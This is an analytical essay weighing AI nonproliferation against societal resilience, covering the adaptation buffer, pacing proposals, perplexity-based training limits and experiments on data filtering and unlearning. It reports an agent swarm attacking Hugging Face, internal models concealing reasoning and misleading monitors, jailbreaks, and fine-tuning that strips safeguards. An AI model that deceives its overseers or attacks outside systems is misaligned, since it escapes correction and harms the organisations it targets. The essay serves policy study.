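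How long a restriction lasts depends partly on the falling cost of training and partly on the decisions of a fairly small number of developers. Until a terrorist group can afford to train its own model, it depends on a well-funded company publishing one or on theft. Narayanan and Kapoor think no one can control those developers' decisions. They argue that many organisations have already published their code, data and training methods, and that wealthy states can easily afford to train advanced models, so a limit would need unprecedented international coordination.

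Supporters of restriction also have a reason to care about the spread of models that are not weapons. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that the spread of a system that can assist AI research is dangerous because it increases the number of groups working at the frontier, which makes a pause harder to coordinate. That concern involves a frontier target, and Toner explicitly excludes frontier targets from her argument.

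Another reply is that defenders will always have better models than attackers, so the frontier is what matters after all. A company could use next year's model to find the flaws that attackers would look for with this year's. Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases, and treats it as one way to use the time before a capability spreads.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner says that many opponents of nonproliferation stop once they have shown it to be unworkable, which does nothing about the attacks. Her alternative starts from the time lag between the frontier and the models everyone can get. She calls it an adaptation buffer, a limited period when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. As a formula:

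adaptation buffer = date of wide availability − date when defenders can clearly foresee the capability

There are two ways to lengthen it. The first is to delay wide availability through limited, targeted restrictions. Toner approves of the existing practice in which companies keep their newest models private and comparable open models follow months or years later. The second is to predict dangerous capabilities earlier, for instance through uplift trials for biological weapons.

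Suppose a capability appears at a leading company in January and open-weight models match it in September. Defenders who hear about it immediately have eight months to prepare. If tests the previous July had shown that it was coming, they would have fourteen, and a six-month delay to the open models would make it twenty. If the company instead used the model internally until April without telling anyone, they would have only five. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) raises this last possibility, noting that governments had no mechanism for tracking models that companies used only internally. It ties the success of society's defences to the time between a company's disclosure of a capability to governments and its spread to malicious actors.

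For cybersecurity, Toner suggests using the time to train infrastructure operators, build the latest AI capabilities into widely used defensive software, and plan for recovery from a major attack. For biology, she lists screening of DNA orders, disease monitoring, stockpiles of protective equipment and broad-spectrum antivirals. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these as a sketch. By April 2025 she thought the buffer had begun for models that help novices create known pathogens, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so.

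Anthropic's limited release of Mythos in April 2026, called Project Glasswing, was close to an adaptation buffer in practice. According to *The Deferral Trap*, from the Center for Public Policy and Private Enterprise, it was meant to let defenders get ahead before others had equivalent models. Ee and Kraprayoon put the usual lag of open-weight models at about eight months. If that held for Mythos's hacking ability, comparable open models would appear around December 2026.

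Ee and Kraprayoon support this kind of managed access but acknowledge its drawbacks: it postpones the benefits of new models, makes it hard for outsiders to check a developer's claims, and divides organisations into those that have the technology and those that do not. They also warn that delay alone achieves little. China kept Covid-19 out for two years, they write, but its vaccines were weaker than Western ones and many elderly people went without them, so a devastating wave of deaths followed when the "zero Covid" policy ended. In their view, most hospitals, water utilities and ports would need money, trained staff and tools adapted to their systems before access to a powerful model would help them much.

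### Where Toner thinks the argument runs out

Toner says adaptation might fail if AI advances very quickly. Within a few years, governments could face several new kinds of attack, economic disruption and the danger of losing control of superintelligent systems, and in that case she does not "particularly like our chances". Even one threat could be too much if the buffer was short or the necessary changes were hard to make. A buffer can also end without a new release, if someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already released better at hacking.

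Her argument covers misuse but not the danger of AI systems escaping human control. She writes that people have long experience of adapting to the misuse of tools but none of dealing with machines smarter than themselves, so she is much less hopeful about adapting to that danger.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more confident. They expect the defences that protect infrastructure from human attackers to protect it from misaligned AI too, and regard deception by AI systems as an engineering problem that better AI will help to solve. They also expect people to keep control of important decisions, so a system with bad judgement will fail at minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones. Much of the argument depends on this last expectation, because someone who doubts it could accept everything Toner says about phishing and pathogens and still want to restrict the most advanced systems.

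Toner suspects that many advocates of nonproliferation are in that position. When she presses them, she often finds that they worry at least as much about losing control of AI as about terrorism, and expect progress so fast that restrictions would matter only briefly. The measures they want, such as delaying open releases by a year or two, are close to her own. She thinks they emphasise terrorists because that concern sounds more respectable, and end up appearing to support permanent and intrusive controls.

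### Guarding the remaining steps

Narayanan and Kapoor want to put the main defences at the steps an attacker must still complete after getting a model's help. A bioterrorist still has to grow cells without killing them or becoming infected, and a phishing email still has to get past the recipient's filters, browser and operating system. Phishing defences have improved over decades of use against human attackers.

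A 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute offers the early internet as a precedent. Worms that spread between computers did billions of dollars of damage, and the remedies were better browsers and operating systems, faster patching, automated testing and rewards for people who reported flaws, rather than restrictions on access to computers. The essay also points to tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks it. These tools have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and defenders came to rely on them even though they were free to everyone. The essay acknowledges that the transition was painful, that fifteen-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites, and that government action might have reduced the damage.

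Downstream defences cannot prevent harms that need no further steps after the model's output. A sexual image of a child is already harmful when the model produces it, and a defender can only limit how far it spreads. The argument is also weaker if AI helps attackers with the steps that others are guarding. Narayanan and Kapoor say that measures against existing bioterrorism will "also be effective" against bioterrorists who use AI. But in 2024 they criticised an OpenAI study for testing only whether a model helped people find information. The "real question", they wrote, was whether AI could help someone acquire a laboratory, reagents and equipment. If it can, controls on materials may stop fewer attackers than they do now.

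Defences may also arrive too late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes work on resilience as "uneven and largely untested", and considers the balance between attack and defence uncertain.

A developer might want to count these defences when arguing that its model is safe to release. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows where they would enter the calculation. Safeguards make it harder for an attacker to get a model's help. Defences in society don't change that, but they lower an attack's chance of success or the harm a successful attack does. In principle, a developer could argue that a model strengthens society enough to be safe on balance even if some people misuse it. This would be hard to argue well, because the company would be relying on hospitals and utilities it does not control.

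In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that downstream defences impose "a great cost on the rest of society". For example, everyone now has to judge photographs more sceptically because a realistic image is no longer evidence that something happened. They thought developers should bear some of the cost, since developers profit from the good uses, but they knew of no legal way to require this. In 2026 they wrote that one advantage of resilience is that it "does not impose costs on AI companies". Both statements may be accurate, but sparing AI companies the cost is not enough to justify a policy that leaves hospitals to pay for protection against those companies' products.

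### Resilience when experts disagree

Narayanan and Kapoor's broader case for resilience rests on the claim that experts will not agree about AI risk any time soon. Forecasters have no record of similar past events and no reliable model, so their estimates of the risk of catastrophe vary enormously. A compromise between the camps would not work, because a measure that helps against one danger may worsen another. For example, limiting powerful AI to a few companies might contain a superintelligence, but it could also leave many applications dependent on one model, so that a single flaw exposes all of them. In the 2000s, worms exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the same way.

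They therefore favour policies that would help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions turn out to be wrong. They sort resilience measures into four groups and argue that three would be worthwhile whatever happens: protecting institutions such as the free press, building technical knowledge in government, and preparing defences and early-warning systems. The fourth group includes open model releases, which they recommend despite the danger from a superintelligent system, provided policymakers stay ready to change course. But nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded, so this group does not meet their own standard.

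They define nonproliferation broadly, including export controls and licences but also training models to forget dangerous knowledge and relying on a model to decide which requests are safe. With limited exceptions, they think such measures weaken resilience over time. This is hard to reconcile with their remark that safety training makes misuse harder for casual attackers. Training a model to refuse requests for pathogen instructions also doesn't prevent anyone from screening DNA orders. Their stronger point is that relying on restriction draws attention away from other defences, which then aren't ready when a model leaks.

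### Extraordinary government intervention

The 2026 essay responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who argued that AI's unpredictable abilities justify extraordinary regulation, including stopping companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts on anticipated rather than demonstrated harm, restricts people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking through emergency powers or executive orders. They argue that more extraordinary interventions need stronger justification.

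On this scale, voluntary testing before release ranks low, and they regard chip export controls as modest. Effective nonproliferation would rank much higher, because it would require licences for releases and limits on open-weight models and possibly on access to closed ones. They ask supporters of nonproliferation to say where they would stop. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information on the internet. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime, so it restricted the use of the information but not its availability.

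In June 2026 Anthropic shut down its Mythos and Fable models after the American government intervened over an alleged jailbreak. The two sides disagreed about the evidence and whether Anthropic had refused to fix the problem. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that the government published no threshold or technical finding, allowed no independent review, and should have focused on the underfunded code that Mythos could help repair. On that account, the intervention had at least two of the three features, since it restricted a company for what others might do with its product and bypassed ordinary procedure.

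Some readers who sympathised with the essay doubted that resilience would be enough in the short term. One commenter on Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, largely agreed with them but thought that interim nonproliferation might be necessary "quite soon (or even yesterday)", citing Glasswing, and that some periods for adaptation could be very hard to use. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a short-term restriction might help, but say little about who should impose it or when it should end. Toner's formula suggests that a restriction is worth extending only while defenders are using the extra time.

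Another commenter sarcastically summarised the proposal that AI safety needs better ordinary policymaking as "government functioning properly". Kapoor and Narayanan have little reply. They say decades of accumulated procedures and opportunities to block decisions have hobbled the federal government, and acknowledge that resilience needs money from Congress, cooperation between agencies and action by many organisations. An executive order restricting one company needs none of these, which they say is why restriction tempts governments even where they expect it to work less well.

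## The argument for restricting capabilities at the source

Defending downstream depends on thousands of hospitals, utilities and suppliers. Supporters of capability restriction would rather concentrate on the few companies that train the most capable models. Their argument has four premises:

1. Some attacks are far cheaper to carry out than to stop.
2. A developer that has published a model's weights (its trained parameters) cannot take them back.
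3. Safeguards placed over a capability that the model still has are unreliable.
4. If the danger is an AI system acting on its own, there may be no later stage at which anyone can defend.

Proponents conclude that developers or governments should restrict dangerous capabilities at the source, if necessary by not training the models at all. The last premise does not depend on there being an attacker, so someone who worries little about terrorists and hackers could still reach the conclusion from it alone.

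### Attacks that cost less than defences

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom states the first premise in general form. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white or grey, meaning beneficial or mixed. A black ball is a technology that, by default, ruins the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one so far through luck, and people cannot un-invent a technology.

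Bostrom's best-known example is nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recounts that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of harnessing atomic power as "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard read the remark the next day and sketched a nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need enriched uranium or plutonium, which few groups can produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one at home from ordinary materials. A few people would use such a weapon whatever the consequences for themselves. If one person in a million would do so, that would be 8,000 people worldwide, and police who stopped 99 per cent of them would leave 80.

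Bostrom considers four responses: limiting technological development, changing people's motives, policing strict enough to stop almost any individual, and global governance strong enough to stop states. He expects the first two to achieve little alone and concentrates on policing and governance, although he acknowledges that surveillance on that scale could help a tyrant. People who want only to restrict AI models would not go that far, so his argument helps them mainly by showing how intrusive the alternative might be. Once anyone can run a dangerous model, a government that still relies on control has to watch everyone, as in Toner's imaginary history of nuclear weapons.

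Whether AI brings the world closer to Bostrom's scenario of a home-made bomb depends on the kind of attack. In software, a company that finds a flaw can write one repair and send it to millions of machines, and it can run the attackers' tools on its own code before release. The weak point is installation, since a hospital may keep running the old version for years. In biology, a contagious pathogen spreads by itself, while people have to design, test and manufacture a vaccine and then give it to one person at a time. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast.

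The premise is therefore strong for a released pathogen. It is weaker for making one, which still takes laboratory skill and materials that other people can control, and weaker still for most software. On this reasoning, long-lasting restrictions make more sense for virology than for hacking, and Anthropic's limits on Mythos are easier to defend as a head start for people repairing software than as a permanent ban.

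### Nonproliferation applied to AI

Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep weaponizable AI away from "rogue actors", by which they mean terrorist groups and small pariah states. Their nonproliferation policy has three parts.

*Compute security* means knowing where the most advanced AI chips are and preventing smuggling. Governments would monitor shipments, track inventories, report suspicious orders to allies and check that owners had retired obsolete chips. Manufacturers could update the chips' built-in software so that each chip reports its location. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to controls on fissile material and the ingredients of chemical weapons.

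*Information security* means protecting the weights of the most advanced models from theft. Developers can patch known holes in their computer systems fairly easily, but guarding against their own employees is harder, particularly if they want research to continue at a normal speed.

*AI security* covers technical measures that detect and prevent malicious use, such as training models to refuse harmful requests. Companies would also verify who their customers are, much as DNA suppliers screen orders.

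The pillars block three routes to a dangerous model: training one, stealing one and using somebody else's. A developer that publishes its weights opens all three to some extent, because anyone can get the model without stealing it, the developer can no longer see who uses it, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Hendrycks and colleagues say that open-weight models increase the risk and call for careful policies on them. The falling costs that Toner describes limit how long chip controls can work.

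Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the same policy to restrain the United States or China. They say voluntary industry pauses cannot change the competition between states, and propose deterrence instead. A state that made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by secretly degrading a training run or, at the extreme, attacking the datacentre. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the AI superpowers. This approach also restricts capabilities at the source, but through sabotage or the threat of it rather than a treaty.

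Deterrence depends on rivals noticing a dangerous project in time and agreeing roughly on what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues call both tasks "wicked problems", meaning open-ended ones with no technical fix. They recommend that states build datacentres far from cities and explain in advance how they would escalate.

### Releases that nobody can reverse

The second premise, that releasing a model's weights can't be undone, is hard to dispute. Once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, a developer that discovers a dangerous capability in the model can only warn them. A developer that keeps the weights private can still publish them later. If nobody is sure how dangerous a model is, this difference is a reason to wait, even if the model will probably turn out to be harmless.

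Withholding a model delays attackers only until a rival publishes an equally capable one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article hostile to his proposals.

Suppose five developers have comparable models and each has a 10 per cent chance of publishing its own within a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. If one company promises never to publish, the chance falls only to 34 per cent. If a law binds four of the five, it falls to 10 per cent. On these numbers, restraint by a single company accomplishes little, so people who accept the premise have good reason to seek laws and treaties. The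 figures would be worse if one company's release made the others more willing to publish.

The reply about rivals has its own weakness, because every developer can use it. Each of the five might honestly say that its model makes little difference, since somebody else will publish one, but if they all publish for that reason, they make the claim true.

Withholding a model's weights also fails if someone steals them or trains a competing model on the original's answers (distillation). The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants stronger protection against both, and restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

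### Safeguards and the experts' view of them

Users have repeatedly bypassed the safeguards in leading models, and supporters of restriction conclude that the capability itself must be removed. This does not follow directly, because an unreliable filter still stops some attackers, and removing a capability is worthwhile only if the removal is more reliable than the filter. Researchers have tested whether it is.

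*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence of what specialists think, though its terms differ from the ones in this debate. It reports a survey in which 76 experts judged 27 measures against four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The survey used "capability restrictions" to mean limits on what a deployed model may do, such as preventing it from browsing the web or pursuing long tasks by itself, and listed unlearning as a separate measure.

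Neither was among the eight measures that Uuk and colleagues identified as priorities. They chose these based on how strongly experts agreed that a measure would work across all four risks and how often experts included it in their preferred combinations. Doubts about feasibility are unlikely to explain the omission, since at least 91 per cent of the experts considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible. Filtering a model's inputs and outputs did make the list, with between 51 and 84 per cent agreeing that it would reduce risk, depending on the type of risk. These experts evidently thought that imperfect safeguards could still be useful.

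Another priority measure, "intolerable risk thresholds", comes closer to the strict form of restriction. A third party would set limits on risk or capability, and crossing one would immediately halt development or deployment. Between 51 and 78 per cent of the experts agreed that this would work.

The survey recorded experts' opinions on how effective each measure would be if the law required it and competent regulators oversaw it. Only 7.9 per cent of the sample worked in industry. The survey predates the 2026 incidents in which AI agents attacked outside organisations during tests.

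### When the system itself is the danger

Downstream defences against misuse target the steps a person must still complete after getting a model's help. But a system pursuing its own goals might begin acting before any release, while still on its developer's computers, and could carry out many of those steps without a human accomplice.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) relies heavily on the July attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. The attack did little economic damage, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months of his September essay, a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gives no calculation for the timeline or the damage estimate.

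In July, defence was still possible at a later stage. The security team at Hugging Face, an ordinary company, noticed the attack, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in ordinary defences. But the agents had already got in, and a team that can detect this year's systems may not be able to detect later ones.

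The argument for restricting capabilities depends largely on whether people can still tell what a more capable model is doing. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen unnamed sources, describes internal models that have concealed their reasoning or given human monitors misleading accounts of it. If companies build models smarter than people, one researcher told Mills, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully." In that case, a developer's own monitors and its pre-release tests would both fail. Outsiders cannot check the sources' account of the unreleased models.

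The speed of development also matters. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and says this has not happened and is not inevitable. But even partial automation of AI development could shorten the time between models. Defenders who need eight months to prepare for a capability could then face new ones before they finish.

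### Halting development or slowing it

The most direct response to a danger that nobody can contain is to stop the work that creates it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* favours building the legal and technical means for an internationally coordinated halt to frontier AI work. Mills reports that some people inside the leading companies now think they should stop training new models entirely. The argument for stopping is that testing can show a system is dangerous only after someone has built it, which may be too late if the system is capable enough.

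In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from the models of 2026, and that an extra year or two spent on them before systems reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

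He calls his policy "pacing", and says it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that the evaluators could verify the companies' promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way. Democratic governments would also seek agreements with authoritarian ones. An introduction to the Institute for Progress' *Should We Pace AI Self Improvement* says that slowing down might buy time for better security around biological laboratories as well as for alignment. Pacing is therefore partly a way to prepare downstream defences, and supporters of harm reduction could accept it on those grounds.

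In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that only the worry about authoritarian states depends on who takes part in a pause. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If he would not, they disagree about the benefits and whether anyone knows how to build such systems safely, and Mowshowitz sees no explanation for Amodei's confidence that Anthropic knows how. Amodei's promise to stop has the same gap, because it relies on the company recognising in time that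 it was wrong.

The new essay also proposes a law for frontier developers only. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that companies would have to assess risks when they began training a frontier model, began using it internally, or released it, and that regulators could block any of these steps. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop its successors, except for safety work. Amodei proposes that a qualified agency set capability thresholds, which companies could not cross without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to a cap on computing power but does not suggest what the thresholds should be.

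Anthropic has started to follow parts of the plan voluntarily. It postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January and is testing a 14-day version of the waiting period, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Smaller research projects continue. Earlier in November, the company had released two frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, as Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* points out. These releases are consistent with pacing as Amodei defines it, which is far from a halt.

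### Measuring where to stop

A limit on training needs a measure that works for different companies. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, and its log-perplexity is its average error on text that it did not train on:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability the model gave to each actual token)

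Here N is the number of tokens, and a lower score means better prediction. On OpenAI's main test set, which consists of its own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the three models typically gave the right token a probability of about 37, 40 and 47 per cent. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at scores between 0.70 and 0.68, which would be a probability of about 50 per cent, but writes, "I don't know what those capabilities will be".

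That uncertainty is an argument for limiting training itself. A developer can only try to remove a capability it has thought of, and new capabilities have appeared at levels of predictive accuracy that nobody had identified in advance. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measures, and stay below them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. One possible milestone for moving past the limits is a successor to reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, as developers do now. He also expects that AI could produce a rush of improvements in pretraining as early as 2027, too quickly for research on alignment and monitoring to keep up.

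Pachocki acknowledges several problems. Companies use different test data, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. Teaching a model to reason step by step also makes it much more capable without improving its perplexity, so a developer could stay within the limit and still make large advances.

Davidmanheim (2026), in the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, adds that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models make the same total error of 120 on a passage, which one splits into 150 tokens and the other into 200. Their errors per token are 0.8 and 0.6, so only the second appears to have crossed a limit of 0.7. Dividing by the number of characters would remove this difference, but the companies would still need a common test set. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*,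 considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure of progress. A commentator he quotes prefers it to computing power because so much recent progress comes from using computing power more efficiently.

### Who would enforce a limit

Any limit also needs someone to enforce it, and the two most important governments reacted badly to Amodei's first essay. President Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. They have since agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, a much smaller commitment than a limit on training. Business Standard reports that on 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a common framework for managing AI risks within a year.

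Some opponents distrust the regulator more than the models. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, as saying that the regulator would be the plan's single point of failure and that established companies would end up writing the rules. Supporters of restriction can answer that laboratories racing each other create several points of failure. That answer is stronger for loss of control, where one mistake could affect everyone, than for ordinary misuse.

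### Keeping the strongest models internal

A company can avoid some of these difficulties by training its models and not releasing them. Mills reports that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Some see a compromise in giving outsiders access only through products for businesses, science and mathematics. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk made a similar suggestion in September, saying that he did not expect research to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

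Keeping a model internal is a strong restriction on misuse, because nobody outside the company can download the weights or try to get past the safeguards, and attackers would have to steal the model. It does much less to prevent loss of control. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models. The July attack, for example, involved at least one unreleased model.

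Internal models also help build the next ones, so a company could withhold every product and still move faster towards systems it cannot control. That would also shorten the adaptation buffer, unless the company told outsiders what it had found. Amodei's proposed law would therefore require risk assessments when internal use begins, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic is testing applies whether or not it releases the model.

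## Whether a capability can be kept out of a model

The case for removing a dangerous capability, instead of guarding it with refusals and filters, depends on how hard the capability is to restore. Researchers have tried erasing knowledge from finished models, leaving the relevant material out of the training data, and training a model against the material while it learns everything else. They have then attacked the resulting models to see how much work it takes to restore the capability.

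### Refusing, forgetting and never learning

A language model picks up nearly all of its knowledge in pretraining. In post-training, developers shape how it uses that knowledge. For instance, they teach it to refuse harmful requests, but this does not remove the knowledge.

Unlearning also happens after pretraining but targets the knowledge itself. One common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains the finished model on text it should forget, such as virology papers, and text it should retain. RMU pushes the model's internal activity towards a random pattern on the text to forget and keeps the activity as it was on the text to retain. A related method, circuit breaking, scrambles the activity whenever the model begins to process the forbidden subject.

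Data filtering acts earlier. Developers search the training text for the dangerous material and take it out, so the model never sees it.

Tamper resistance is how much further training, or fine-tuning, it takes to restore a capability that developers removed or suppressed. It matters most for open-weight models. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, cite studies in which researchers undid existing safeguards within several hundred fine-tuning steps, each an update of the model's parameters on a small batch of text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, attribute this to how models store knowledge, since pretraining does not put what a model learns about a subject such as virology in one place where a developer could later remove it.

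### Filtering the training text

EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, ran the *Deep Ignorance* experiments jointly with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The team released a first version in August 2025 and revised it in February 2026. They wanted to build models without useful knowledge of biological weapons. As a harmless stand-in for that knowledge, they used the material covered by WMDP-Bio, a public test of roughly 1,200 multiple-choice questions on background biology that a weapon-maker would need.

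The researchers first labelled the training text. A language model drew up a list of about 6,000 terms from 24,453 scientific papers on the subject, and a simple text search looked for those terms in more than 400 million documents. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, about 92 per cent of the pretraining documents, stayed in. A small trained classifier then estimated how likely each remaining document was to concern the target subject. A leaflet telling people to cover their coughs might mention pathogens and still pass, while a description of how to create a pathogen would not.

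The team tried two filters. The strong filter removed every document that the word search had caught, without using the classifier. This was about 8 per cent of the pretraining text and 9 per cent of the text for a final phase, in which developers add more specialist material. The weak filter used the classifier in that final phase and removed only about 5 per cent of the phase's text.

They then trained each model from scratch. All had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens, so any difference between them came from the data. One was trained on the unfiltered text for comparison. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training.

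In tests, the filter worked on the stand-in. When the models had to complete an answer without seeing the options listed, the filtered ones did no better than chance. On ordinary multiple-choice questions they scored lower than the unfiltered model, though circuit breaking lowered scores further. O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of unrelated abilities, but EleutherAI's blog post on the same work, *Deep Ignorance*, reports a small drop on a general-knowledge test under the strong filter. The group was surprised that the drop was so small, given how much harmless text the word search had discarded, and concluded that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much.

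### Training the knowledge back in

The team then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the filtered models on the same collection of papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. Scores on WMDP-Bio rose but stayed below those of the unfiltered model. A model protected only by circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered level after a small amount of this training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models. Someone adapting an open model for a harmless purpose could therefore restore dangerous knowledge by accident if circuit breaking were its only protection.

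EleutherAI claims that its filter makes a model resistant to attack, but not robust. It expects an attacker with unlimited good data to succeed and hopes the delay will be enough against attackers who have little. Stephen Casper, one of the study's two lead authors, went further in a statement published by the University of Oxford, saying that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". His claim is too strong, because the model's scores did rise under further training.

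O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many. Anyone able to run a hundred steps has the computers and expertise to run several thousand more for little extra money. They think good data may be the real obstacle. Creating the WMDP questions and papers cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material should be harder to collect than a harmless stand-in. This is somewhat reassuring about a small group of amateurs, but much less so about a state laboratory, which may already have the data. Nobody has measured how the effort of collecting such data relates to how well it works.

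### Information supplied in the prompt

A model can also use information it never learned in training if someone puts it in the prompt or the model finds it with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues used another language model to help write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of papers on the filtered subject. The filtered models did little better than chance on the questions alone, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when they were also given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to filtering blocked this, but fine-tuning removed the circuit breaking, and no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together.

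The damage depends on what an attacker wants from the model. In 2025 the team reasoned that someone who could find the right document could read it themselves, so a model that needed the document added little. O'Brien (2026), writing on the forum LessWrong this autumn, thinks this was a mistake from the era of chatbots. He knows how to code, yet he gets "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. Likewise, a model that can read a protocol, plan the work and fix what goes wrong could greatly help an attacker without supplying any facts of its own.

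He now worries that his paper was too optimistic and that companies will treat filtering as a complete solution. In his view, an open-weight model is safe only if it can neither learn the dangerous material nor reason about it when someone supplies it. He says no one yet has the science to build such a model.

The same weakness can be useful when a model stays on its developer's computers. EleutherAI suggests that a company could train a model without sensitive knowledge and connect it to a database of that material only for users it trusts.

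### Removing words instead of documents

Filtering whole documents is crude. Rathi and Radford's examples include a web article about hydroponic farming that mentions salmonella in passing. A document filter must either keep the medical sentence or discard the whole article. Keeping too many such sentences is risky, because models learn from small fragments of text. OpenAI's early model GPT-2 learned basic French from phrases scattered through English pages.

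Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens in two ways. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical words but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces those words with a blank placeholder, so the model never sees them. To label the tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features a person can describe, such as "references to health". They marked the tokens that strongly activated several medical features, then trained a much smaller classifier, which needed much less compute, to imitate the labels.

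One study tested data filtering on models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models large enough to show dangerous abilities were too expensive to train, so the study used medicine as the subject to forget and biology as the neighbouring subject to keep. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering individual tokens damaged knowledge of biology less than filtering whole documents.

Their most striking number is a ratio:

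compute slowdown = computing used to train the filtered model ÷ computing an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well

After token removal, the largest model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. Both methods had a greater effect on larger models. The filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams, and one such model called bone cysts a type of bacteria.

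The 7,000-fold slowdown does not mean the knowledge is 7,000 times harder to restore. Rathi and Radford measured that separately, by fine-tuning each model on medical papers until it matched the unfiltered one. At 1.8 billion parameters, models trained with token removal needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens to recover as those treated with RMU. Loss masking required 3 times as many, and document filtering only 1.5 times. The slowdown from filtering grows with scale, but larger models, filtered or not, also needed less fine-tuning to recover relative to the compute used for pretraining.

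### Training against the material

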